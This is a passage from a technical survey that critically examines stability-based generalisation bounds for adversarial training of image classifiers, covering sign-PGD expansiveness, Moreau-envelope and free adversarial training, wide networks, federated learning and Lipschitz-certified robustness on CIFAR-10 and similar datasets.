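The step therefore multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + α(β + qL_z). In Xiao and colleagues' proof, every step adds a constant to that distance, even when u = v. With bounded expansiveness, identical runs stay identical until a step uses the replaced example, whose average contribution to the distance is at most 2αL/n per step.

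To turn the distance between the weights into a difference in loss, Tian and Mao add the effect of the weights, L, to the effect of the moving evaluation attack, L_x·q(J). For step sizes of at most 1/β and an evaluation attack with finite q at c = 0, the expected gap is at most

(L + L_x q(J)) · (2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + q(π)L_z/β)^t, with t running from 0 to T.

If the clean loss is convex in the weights, the 2 inside the sum becomes a 1. If it is strongly convex with curvature μ and q(π) is below μ/(2L_z), the sum stays finite however long training lasts. This bound on q(π) is hard to meet. For μ = 0.0005 and L_z = 1, q(π) would have to be below 0.00025, but it is 0.9 for the ℓ2 attack above.

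### The price in training steps

The sum contains powers of a number that is at least 2, so the bound at least doubles with every step. The table shows when several non-convex bounds reach 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, with ε = 8/255 and all other constants set to 1. The last row gives the bound from the waiting-time argument in the section on attack size, which uses only the probability that single-example training has picked the replaced example.

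| Bound | Step size | n = 50,000 | n = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Mao, no attack (q = 0) | 1/β | step 14 | step 24 |
| Tian and Mao, both attacks with q = 1 | 1/β | step 9 | step 15 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1/(βt) | step 16 | step 16 |
| Waiting time, any attack | any | step 50,000 | step 50 million |

A thousand times more data allows ten more steps in the first row and no more in the third. After one epoch with batches of 128 images, the bound in the first row is about 4 × 10¹¹³. Lei and colleagues had already criticised some of Farnia and Ozdaglar's bounds for growing exponentially with the number of iterations.

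Part of this growth comes from rounding every step size up to 1/β. With steps of 0.01 and q = 1, the growth factor is 1.02 instead of 3, and the bound reaches 1 after about 510 steps.

Hardt and colleagues' method for non-convex losses gives a much better bound. Their proof requires only a limit on the growth factor, so it still works with β + qL_z in place of β. For step sizes of 1/t, q = 1 and the adversarial loss h, the bound after one pass is 0.05 with 50,000 images and 0.005 with 50 million. The best version of Xiao and colleagues' bound was 0.50 after one pass, and more data would hardly lower it. The step sizes are still unrealistically small, but using Hardt and colleagues' method with β + qL_z has the advantage that Tian and Mao were looking for, without the exponential growth.

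For an exact attack on a convex loss, even less growth is necessary. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* shows that if the attacked input moves at most q times as far as the weights, h is smooth with constant β + qL_z. Because h is also convex, steps of at most 2/(β + qL_z) on a shared example cannot increase the distance between two runs. The expected gap is then at most 2L²Σα_t/n, the same bound as in clean training.

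### What the sign function does

A PGD step moves the input by λG(∇_x ℓ) and then returns it to the budget, where λ is the attack's step size and G is some function of the gradient. In standard PGD, G is the sign function, which Tian and Mao call sign-PGD. If G has Lipschitz constant a, they show that the expansiveness of K steps is at most

(L_z/κ) · ((1 + λaκ)^K − 1).

κ limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input, and L_z limits how fast it changes with the weights. The second limit holds because the weight gradient's rate of change with the input comes from the same mixed second derivatives.

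The sign function has no finite a, because a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a gradient component, and the attack then moves that pixel in the opposite direction. So only the general limit 2ε√d/c applies.

In the training part of the bound, c is the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs, which can be tiny. If the replaced image differs from the original by one grey level in one colour value, a first step with α = 0.1 and L_z = 1 may separate the runs by only 0.0004. The limit on q is then almost 9,000, and the bound on the distance between the weights passes 1 at step 2. For sign-PGD training, the bound is therefore too large to be useful, even though it still contains the factor 1/n.

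Replacing the sign function in PGD does not remove the underlying problem, because the exact ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier also jumps. But a smooth attack can come close to the exact one. Suppose the attacker shifts each input value by ε·tanh(γwᵢ) against the label, where tanh is a smooth curve from −1 to 1 and γ sets its steepness. The expansiveness q is then εγ, and the attack falls short of the largest possible reduction in the margin by at most 0.28εd/γ. A larger γ therefore makes the attack more accurate but also more expansive. With γ = 1,000 on CIFAR-10, q is 31 and the shortfall is at most 0.03, compared with the reduction of 0.96 in the example from the first section.

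Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describes a similar trade-off in the number of attack steps. Fewer steps lower the limit on q for a smooth G, but leave the attack further from the worst input. The bounds in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) suggest that updating the perturbation and the weights simultaneously may leave a smaller gap than fully optimising the perturbation before each weight update.

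### The constant that does not shrink

A different problem arises when sign-PGD is the evaluation attack. Let δ be the uniform argument stability and Q(c) the probability that the two runs end up closer together than c. Tian and Mao prove that the uniform stability of the evaluation loss is at most

(L + L_x q_c(J))·δ + 2ε√d·L_x·Q(c).

The second term covers runs too close together for q_c to apply, and it assumes that the attack moves their inputs as far apart as the budget allows. For sign-PGD, a smaller c lowers Q(c) but raises q_c. Tian and Mao let c shrink as 1/√n. The first term then vanishes as n grows, and what remains is at most

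(1 − δ/M) · 2ε√d · L_x,

where M is the largest possible distance between the runs. On CIFAR-10 this is about 3.5L_x when δ is small, so for a loss between 0 and 1 it is vacuous once L_x exceeds 0.29. The constant even grows as training becomes more stable. Tian and Mao read this as a sign of an "intrinsic difficulty", although they add that the true gap may still vanish.

For a fixed number of steps, it does vanish. Q(c) includes the cases in which the two runs have identical weights, and any attack then produces the same image for both. Leaving those cases out reduces the last term to at most 2ε√d·L_x·T/n, because the two runs differ with probability at most T/n by the waiting-time argument. After 14 steps with n = 50,000, that is 0.001L_x instead of 3.5L_x. Over several passes, T/n exceeds 1, so this argument gives no useful limit.

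The term is also unnecessary for bounding the robust generalisation gap itself, because h has the same Lipschitz constant L in the weights as the clean loss, however far the worst-case input moves when the weights change. The term arises only because sign-PGD approximates the maximum imperfectly, and the quality of its attacks may differ between two runs.

Tian and Mao suggest another way to make Q(c) small, for runs whose mean squared distance falls faster than 1/n². They set c to the mean distance minus a margin. But under their condition, the margin is larger than the mean distance for large n, so c would be negative.

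### Replacing the sign function in training

To test the role of expansiveness, Tian and Mao replaced the sign function with tanh(γx), for γ from 1 to 100,000, and with the raw gradient. At γ = 100,000, tanh(γx) is almost a step function, so the attack is close to sign-PGD. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. All the attacks used ten steps and a budget of 8/255, with λ = 2/255, or 1/255 on SVHN. They then tested each network against its own training attack, against sign-PGD, and without an attack.

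On CIFAR-10, lower values of γ narrowed the gap between training and test error in all three evaluations, and the other two datasets showed similar trends. The CIFAR-10 network with γ = 100,000 showed robust overfitting after epoch 100, while the one with γ = 10 did not. With the raw gradient, all the gaps stayed small throughout training.

But the networks with small gaps were not robust. Those trained with a low γ or the raw gradient had a high error under sign-PGD even on their training images. Tian's thesis calls the difference between the training errors under the strongest attack and under the training attack the robustness gap. The robust test error is then a sum of three parts:

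robust test error = training error under the training attack + robustness gap + robust generalisation gap.

A smoother attack reduced the last part but increased the second. Clean training, where q = 0, is the extreme case. The clean-trained ResNet in *PRBench* had no robust generalisation gap, but its robust test error was 100%.

### Smoother attacks or weaker ones

The experiment changes the strength of the attack along with its expansiveness. Suppose the input gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the limit on q for L_z = κ = 1 and how far ten steps of 2/255 move each value if the gradient stays the same. The budget is eight grey levels.

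| Training attack | Limit on expansiveness | Shift per value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Raw gradient, or tanh with γ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 levels |
| tanh with γ = 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 levels |
| tanh with γ = 100 | about 330 | 8 levels |
| Sign | none | 8 levels |

On these numbers, lowering γ from 100 to 10 more than halves the size of the perturbation. Wang et al. and Xiao et al., who used sign-based PGD throughout, found that smaller perturbation budgets reduce the gap and the late fall in robust accuracy. A weaker attack could therefore explain Tian and Mao's results even if smoothness played no part.

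Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, give direct evidence that the raw-gradient attack needs much larger steps. Because input gradients are small, they searched step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, whereas Tian and Mao used about 0.008. After tuning, seven raw-gradient steps reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.5%, close to the 43.2% reached by sign-PGD. Across four CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the tuned attack left accuracy 0.05 to 1.3 percentage points higher than sign-PGD did.

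Yang and colleagues then found a version of PGD that does not use signs and is slightly stronger than sign-PGD. Standard PGD brings the perturbation back within the budget after every step, which discards information about the size of the gradient. Their method keeps a hidden copy of the perturbation that can grow beyond the budget, and clips it only to compute the gradient and the final image. This attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 42.9%, and they report that using it in adversarial training improves robust accuracy.

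So the sign function is not necessary for a strong attack. But large steps make the attack expansive again, because the limit on q depends on the product λa. For ten steps with the raw gradient and λ = 1, the limit is 1,023. A better test of the theory would be to train networks with several attacks that are about equally strong against the same network but differ in expansiveness.

### Steepest ascent in other norms

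Tian and Mao also place the sign function in a larger family. Each PGD step can be seen as the move of a given length that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. If the ℓ∞ norm measures length, the best move changes every input value by the same amount, which gives the sign function. With the ℓ2 norm, it follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and with the ℓ1 norm, it changes only the input value with the largest gradient component. Other ℓp norms lie in between. In every case, the attack had to stay within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

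On CIFAR-10, a larger p tended to produce a larger gap, and for nearly all values of p from 1.3 upwards the gap exceeded 30 percentage points. Test error rose late in training for p = 2 and p = 6 but not for p = 1. Sign-PGD was again the strongest attack, and networks trained with other norms had a higher training error under sign-PGD than under the attack used to train them.

The proposed explanation is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the update. If every gradient component has size at least r, the constant is at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)), which increases with p. On CIFAR-10, this bound is 3,072 times as large for p = ∞ as for p = 1. However, expansiveness depends on the constant multiplied by the step length, and Tian and Mao used longer steps for smaller p so that the sets of allowed moves had equal volume. Their steps were about 1,130 times as long for p = 1 as for p = ∞, so the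 lower bound on the product grows only by a factor of 2.7 over the whole range, and by about 11% from p = 1 to p = 1.3. The true expansiveness may vary more than this lower bound.

For p = 1, the weakness of the attack is again a simpler explanation. Ten steps that each change one value can alter at most ten of the 3,072 values, so training against this attack is close to clean training. For p = 2, by contrast, each step has Euclidean length 0.21, so ten steps could cover the distance of 1.74 to the corner of the budget.

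Robust overfitting also occurs without the sign function. It appeared for p = 2, and Rice and colleagues saw a mild form of it under an ℓ2 attack, for which PGD normally uses the rescaled gradient.

### When the attack becomes harder to learn

The sign function is the same in every epoch, so something else must change during training to explain why robust test error improves for a hundred epochs before it rises. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions*, study a related property of the attack called local dispersion. It measures how sensitive the perturbation is to the input, while expansiveness measures its sensitivity to the weights.

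The main experiment, described in Tian's thesis, uses the network from a given epoch of adversarial training to attack all the training and test images, then trains a new network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% to 27.7% when the attacks came from epoch 120 instead of epoch 80. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. The rise coincided with the start of robust overfitting, and stronger weight decay reduced both. Neither occurred on MNIST.

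Local dispersion also increased during training, which fits the theory that the attack becomes less regular. The evidence is a correlation, and Tian acknowledges that the theory doesn't fully explain why the dispersion grows.

### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tian and Mao found that test error on these images falls as γ decreases. They suggest that this loss of accuracy may be a side effect of sign-PGD and that better attacks could avoid it.

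The experiment does not support this. As γ goes to zero, the attack disappears and adversarial training turns into clean training, so clean accuracy should improve. The same networks also become more vulnerable to sign-PGD, even on their training images, which is the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Showing that lower clean accuracy is a side effect of the sign function would require a network trained without it that is as robust against strong attacks and more accurate on clean images.

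The trade-off may still be avoidable for other reasons. Tian's thesis describes how one group constructed data where clean and robust accuracy must conflict, and another replied that the conflict came partly from an unrealistically large perturbation budget, which made the classes overlap. At a budget of 8/255 the CIFAR-10 classes do not overlap, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust could exist. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) challenges the common explanation for the trade-off, which is that networks learn hard adversarial examples too poorly and this makes the decision boundary more complicated. Neither side of that disagreement depends on the sign function.

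## Changing the training algorithm to make it stable

Tian and Mao tried to make training more stable by changing the attack. Other researchers keep the attack and change how the weights are updated. The main example is Moreau-envelope training, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Their bound for it has no term proportional to ε, unlike their 2022 bound for SGD.

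### Tying the weights to an anchor

Adversarial training minimises R_S(θ), the average adversarial loss on the training set. Moreau-envelope training adds a second weight vector ω, the anchor, and a quadratic penalty on the distance from it. The result is a new function of the anchor, the Moreau envelope:

M(ω) = min over θ of [R_S(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − ω‖²].

The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. M has the same lowest value as R_S, at the same weights, because the penalty is zero when θ = ω. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to an anchor fixed at zero, which pulls the solution away from the best fit. Training alternates between two problems:

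1. Inner problem. Hold ω fixed and run ordinary adversarial training on θ with the penalty added.
2. Outer problem. Move the anchor part of the way towards the result, ω ← ω + αρ(θ − ω), with αρ at most 1.

If the adversarial loss is convex, the penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex, with curvature at least ρ. Replacing one of n examples changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so the inner minimiser moves by at most 2L/(ρn), even if the loss is not differentiable everywhere.

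The outer objective M has no kinks. Its gradient is ρ(ω − θ), where θ is the inner minimum, and it changes by at most ρ times the distance the anchor ω moves. An outer step with α ≤ 1/ρ therefore cannot push two anchors apart by more than the 2Lα/n that the replaced example contributes. In the earlier regression example, a gradient step of size 0.1 drove two runs on opposite sides of a kink much further apart. With ρ = 1, both inner minima lie exactly at the kink, and an outer step of the same size moves the anchors slightly closer together, from 1.001 and 0.999 to 1.0009 and 0.9991.

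A real inner solver stops short of the minimum. If it ends up within distance e of it, then

expected robust gap ≤ L(2L/n + 2ρe) Σ α_t.

For e = 0, this is the clean bound of Hardt and colleagues, and ε affects it only through L. The solver's error replaces the attack term η, so the error must be around L/(ρn) to keep the 1/n rate. Xiao and colleagues calculate that SGD needs about n² inner steps for this, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. On convex losses, plain SGD needs about as many steps to become stable, so the new method has no theoretical advantage in computation. It still needs much less computation and memory than smoothing each example's loss separately, which requires on the order of n^4.5 steps and a separate copy of the network for every example.

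### When the loss curves downwards

The method's main theoretical advantage is for nonconvex losses. A function is ν-weakly convex if adding (ν/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex, so ν limits how sharply it can curve downwards. If the clean loss is β-smooth, it is β-weakly convex. So is the adversarial loss, because the clean loss plus (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex for every perturbed input, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

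If ρ exceeds ν, the penalty outweighs the downward curvature. The inner problem is strongly convex again, with curvature ρ − ν, and its minimum moves by at most 2L/((ρ − ν)n) when one example changes. M is smooth but no longer convex, so outer steps can push two anchors apart. For outer steps that shrink as c/t and a sufficiently accurate inner solver, the theorem bounds the expected gap by a term of order

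L²T^q / (min{ν, ρ − ν}·n), with q < 1,

where T counts outer steps.

The proof has a flaw. It borrows the waiting-time argument of Hardt and colleagues, in which two runs stay identical until SGD picks the replaced example. Here every outer step depends on an inner problem that uses the whole training set, so the anchors can differ after the first step. However, the replaced example's influence already carries a factor of 1/n, and the waiting time is unnecessary. For ρ ≥ 2ν and the outer steps that the experiments use, α_t = 1/(ρt), adding up the contributions directly gives

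expected robust gap ≤ 2L²T/((ρ − ν)n) + 2LTe.

With n = 50,000, L = ρ − ν = 1 and an exact inner solver, this is 0.008 after 200 outer steps.

### Settings in theory and practice

In practice, each inner problem lasts one epoch, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. With batches of 128 images, an epoch is 391 inner steps, whereas the theorem requires billions. When L = ρ − ν = 1, the paper's convergence result for SGD guarantees an error of about 0.05 at best after 391 steps, but the theorem requires about 0.00002. An error of 0.05 raises the bound above from 0.008 to 20.

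The experiments do not measure ν, so nobody knows whether ρ exceeded it. The step size also limits ρ. The main overfitting experiments start training with steps of 0.1, and plain gradient steps of that size on the penalty alone diverge if ρ is above 20. The schedule can therefore satisfy the theorem only if ν is below 20. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated β at 1,692 for a small MNIST network, although ν may be much smaller than β.

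A toy experiment comes closer to the theory. Xiao and colleagues fitted ten weights to points from a standard Gaussian distribution, using the sum of absolute errors as the loss. As the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, the new method's gap went quickly to zero, but SGD's did not. SGD's result is strange because the covering argument in the section on attack size implies that the gap of such a small model should vanish as n grows if the weights stay in a bounded region. The persistent difference probably reflects something other than the generalisation gap, such as SGD jumping back and forth around the minimum.

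### Results on CIFAR-10

Moreau-envelope training prevented the late decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Under SGD, that accuracy began to fall around epoch 100.

The table gives the robust test accuracy of a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The extra data are images labelled by another classifier.

| Training | Adversarial loss | TRADES |
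|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Moreau envelope | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| SGD, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Moreau envelope, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

Moreau-envelope training adds 0.7 to 0.9 points with the adversarial loss and 3.3 points with TRADES, whereas extra data add about 7.5 points in every comparison. Using both adds almost exactly the sum of the two gains. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their theory, in which the algorithm removes the term with ε and more data reduce the term with 1/n. But any two improvements that work independently would have additive gains, and two terms in an upper bound need not correspond to separate causes of error.

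The theory also does not explain why the gain is four times as large with TRADES, since both losses have kinks from taking a maximum over perturbed inputs.

### Weight averaging without the penalty

The outer step is a form of weight averaging. With α_t = 1/(ρt), the anchor is the plain average of the final weights from each inner problem. If ρ is zero and the averaging stays the same, the method becomes stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a common technique that trains a network as usual and then evaluates the average of its weights.

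Two experiments with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging. Varying the penalty coefficient ρ from 0.00001 to 100,000 gave robust accuracies between 62.4% and 63.9%, with no trend. Their mean was 63.1%, compared with 63.2% for averaging without the penalty. A coefficient of 100,000 should make ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 diverge, so those runs must have used much smaller steps or applied the penalty in some other way.

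Changing the averaging had a large effect. In the second experiment, each update kept a fixed share τ of the old anchor:

| Share kept, τ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 56.9% | 58.3% | 62.6% | 63.2% |

With τ = 0, the method keeps the penalty but does no averaging, and it performed about as well as SGD. So the improvement comes from averaging, while the theorem depends on the penalty. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that SWA is about as accurate as their method in practice, and they present the guarantee as their method's advantage. But for the networks they trained, the guarantee depends on conditions that the experiments do not establish.

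Averaging could help for reasons unrelated to stability. After 200 epochs, half of an equal average comes from the first 100, before robust overfitting starts, so averaging may work partly like early stopping. It may also reduce the fitting of noisy labels, as Dong and colleagues suspected their penalty did by pulling predictions towards averaged ones. Training pairs of networks on data sets that differ in one image, with and without averaging, would test the stability explanation directly. The paper does not report this test.

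### Updating the weights and the attack together

Free adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update:

1. Draw a batch and start from a random perturbation of each image.
2. Calculate the gradients with respect to the weights and the images in one pass through the network.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it.
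4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of k times, then draw a new batch.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia analyse the method in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*. For an ℓ2 attack, batches of b images and T weight updates with shrinking step sizes, their bound on the expected gap is of order

(b/n)·(T/k)^(λ/(1+λ)), with λ = βc(1 + βc/k + sψβ)^(k−1).

Here c sets the step size for the weights, s is the length of an attack step, and 1/ψ is the smallest length an input gradient can have during training. The corresponding bound for PGD training is of order (T/n)^(λ/(1+λ)) with λ = βc, so it does not shrink if T grows in proportion to n. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the free method may generalise better.

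The exponent weakens this conclusion. The measured input gradients were about 0.001, which makes ψ about 1,000. With β = c = 1, k = 4 and attack steps of length 0.1, λ is over a million, and the bound is almost exactly bT/(kn). The waiting-time argument also gives bT/(kn), without any assumption about gradients. T weight updates use only T/k batches, so the chance that two runs have used the replaced example is at most bT/(kn). After 391 updates with batches of 128, this limits the gap to 0.25, compared with 1.0 for PGD training. The difference comes entirely from using each batch four times, not from any smoothing effect of the simultaneous updates.

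The assumption about input gradients is also doubtful late in training, because these gradients approach zero as a network becomes confident on an image. The theorem does not apply to ℓ∞ attacks.

The measured gaps are nevertheless much smaller. Cheng and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD:

| Method | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
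|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 points |
| One-step attack | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 points |
| Free, k = 2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 points |
| Free, k = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 points |
| Free, k = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 points |
| Free, k = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 points |

The gap is 44 points smaller with the free method at k = 8 than with ten-step PGD. Lower accuracy on the training images accounts for 39.5 of those points, and higher accuracy on the test images for only 4.5. Under an ℓ2 attack, the gap falls from 34.4 to 8.9 points while test accuracy stays at about 65.5%. The network with k = 2 has a small ℓ∞ gap mainly because it is not very robust on any images.

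Shorter effective training is a simpler explanation than stability. For the same number of weight updates, the free method with k = 8 makes an eighth as many passes through the training set. Early stopping has a similar effect and gives better results. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped 18-layer ResNet reached 53.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack with the same budget. The PGD network in the table was trained to the end, by which point robust overfitting had lowered its test accuracy.

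Two further experiments do not settle the cause. The free networks also withstood Square Attack and attacks designed against other networks better than the PGD networks did, so misleading gradients probably do not explain their higher test accuracy. When the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images with the number of updates fixed, the free networks' generalisation gap fell faster than the PGD networks' gap. The bound predicts this, but both methods also made fewer passes through the larger training set.

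### Very wide two-layer networks

All the useful bounds for constant step sizes so far require a convex loss. Zhang, Wang and Arora extend one of them to a two-layer neural network in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. The network has m hidden units and a smooth activation function, and is trained with the logistic loss to separate two classes. Training changes only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed at absolute value 1/√m. The theorem allows any starting weights and any set of perturbations that keeps the length of every input at most C.

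With fixed output weights of this size, the adversarial loss is weakly convex with constant

ν = HC²/√m,

where H is the smoothness constant of the activation. A wider network is therefore closer to convex. If m is at least H²C⁴α²(T + 1)², the downward curvature can increase the distance between two runs by only a constant factor over the whole run. The proof then gives

‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ about 9Cα(√T + T/n)

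for full-batch gradient descent with exact attacks. This is roughly twice the bound of Bassily and colleagues for convex losses with kinks, with C in place of L.

The logistic loss also leads to a stronger conclusion about test error. Its slope is never larger than its value, so a small move in the weights can change an example's loss by only a small fraction. If a is C times the largest distance between the two runs, and a is below 1, then

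expected robust test loss ≤ expected robust training loss / (1 − a).

For a = 0.1, the robust test loss is at most 11% higher than the training loss, so when the training loss is very small, the gap between them is too.

Zhang, Wang and Arora describe the width condition as a form of early stopping, because it limits T for a given m. For CIFAR-10 images, C is 55.4, so with H = 1 and a million hidden units, αT can be at most about 0.33. The step sizes in Rice and colleagues' schedule sum to about 4,100. Real networks keep becoming more robust for a hundred epochs after passing this limit, so exceeding it means that the proof no longer applies, but not that overfitting has started.

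The best rate in the paper is a robust test loss of order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This rate requires that a nearly perfect robust network exist close to the starting weights. It also requires on the order of n² hidden units and n² training steps. If the constants are 1, CIFAR-10 would need 2.5 billion of each, and every step would involve attacking all 50,000 training images.

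Moreau smoothing removes the √T term from the stability bound and leaves one of order CαT/n. But the paper's guarantee on the robust test loss has the same order with and without smoothing. The envelope lies below the true adversarial loss by up to an amount proportional to 1/ρ, so the envelope is accurate only when ρ is large. The outer step size can be at most 1/ρ, so a large ρ forces small steps and leaves an error of order 1/√T, the same order as the kinks cause without smoothing. The smoothed method also has to solve a complete adversarial training problem at every step. For n² steps, the corollary requires the solution's objective value to be accurate to about n⁻³, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ when n = 50,000, while the version without smoothing requires attacks accurate to about 1/n. The main text has no experiments that show whether smoothing improves training.

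### Smoothing in federated training

Federated learning trains one network on data that stay with separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy on its own data, and a server averages the weights. *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) uses on-average stability to compare three ways of handling the non-smooth adversarial loss in this setting.

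The table gives their bounds for K clients with at least n examples each, without constant factors. T is the number of rounds of averaging, Δ is the initial excess loss, and D measures how much the clients' clean and attacked data differ from the overall distribution.

| Approach | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| "Surrogate" loss | εT log T + [T√(Δ log T) + T log T·(1 + ε)D]/(Kn) |
| Random noise in the weights, averaged over Q gradients | T^(1/4) log T/√Q + [T^(3/4)√Δ + T((1 + ε)D)^(1/3)]/(Kn) |
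| Two-layer network with m hidden units | [√(TΔ) + T(1 + ε²√m)D]/(Kn) |

Ding and colleagues recommend random noise, similar to what Xing and colleagues added, but the formulas are weak support for this choice. The first term of the noise bound does not shrink with more data or a weaker attack. If the hidden constant is 1, bringing that term down to 1 after 10,000 rounds takes about 8,500 noisy gradients per training step. The noise theorem also requires much smaller step sizes than the other two theorems when the network has many weights, so the bounds do not compare equally long training runs.

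The other two approaches do not smooth the loss. The "surrogate" is the ordinary adversarial loss, and the first term of its bound is again an attack term that more data cannot reduce. The bound for wide networks has no such term because it treats the adversarial loss as smooth. But Zhang, Wang and Arora study almost the same networks and find that width makes the adversarial loss nearly convex without removing its kinks, so their bound needs the √T term.

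In experiments on SVHN, random noise produced the smallest gaps. The gap grew with ε and with the differences between the clients' data, as all three bounds suggest. It also shrank as the number of clients increased. The factor 1/(Kn) does not explain this, because dividing the same images among more clients does not increase Kn. With more clients, each one trains on fewer images, so the averaged network may fit the training data less closely. As with free adversarial training, distinguishing this from a gain in stability requires the training and test accuracies as well as the gap.

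## What Lipschitz constants of the network can guarantee

The stability bounds depend on constants of the network that theorists mostly assume rather than measure. One of these, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, limits how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. Designers can build networks for which this constant is known in advance. They can then prove that small attacks on a given image cannot succeed, however the network was trained.

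### Turning a margin into a safe radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. Suppose that moving the input by a Euclidean distance s moves the vector of scores F(x) by at most Λs. The attacker gains most by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up equally, which shrinks the margin between them by at most √2·Λs. So no attack changes the answer as long as its Euclidean length is below

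radius = margin / (√2·Λ),

the certificate that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, place at the centre of their tutorial.

If a network has Λ = 1 and its two highest scores for an image are 0.90 and 0.39, the margin is 0.51 and the radius is 0.36. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), so this image counts as certified at the first two. The calculation takes one evaluation of the network and no search for attacks.

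A large margin does not guarantee robustness if Λ is large too. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary 56-layer ResNet that has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so Λ must be at least 100. For a network with Λ = 1, the certified radius around the same image is 0.24.

These radii are small compared with the Euclidean length of an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, which can reach 1.74. A Euclidean certificate of 36/255 covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to a size of 0.65/255, which is less than one grey level.

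### From 10,000 test images to new images

A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. All remaining images count as certified errors, so the certified error is at least as high as the true robust error.

For a finished network, each test image either is a certified error or is not. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then shows that with probability at least 1 − p the certified error on m test images is within

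√(ln(2/p) / 2m)

of the certified error on new images. For m = 10,000 and p = 0.05, this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If 30% of the test images are certified errors, at most 31.4% of new images will be, and no attack within the radius can push the robust error above that figure. PGD gives no such guarantee, however many test images there are.

The test images must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new images, and researchers must not have used them to choose the network. If they pick the best of 1,000 networks on the same test set, the margin of error rises to 2.3 points.

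This is a much better number than any stability bound gives for a real network, but it does not measure the generalisation gap. Suppose that two networks both have a certified test accuracy of 60%, but one has a certified training accuracy of 60% and the other 100%. Their guarantees are identical, although the first has no certified generalisation gap and the second has a gap of 40 points. The inequality uses neither the training set nor the training algorithm, so it cannot be used to predict the size of the gap from the number of examples or training steps, or to explain what caused it.

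The proof also covers only the mathematical network, not the code that runs it. A common method for estimating a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors of this general kind in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks within that radius succeeded.

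### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Designers can bound Λ in advance by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which ensures that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. They most often build these layers with orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length exactly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine orthogonal matrices with absolute values and with shifts that move features to neighbouring positions, neither of which can increase a distance. Their optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal throughout training, which let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

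The table compares the largest LipNeXt network for each setting with BRONet, the leading network of this type in 2025. All figures are percentages from Hu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
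| | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

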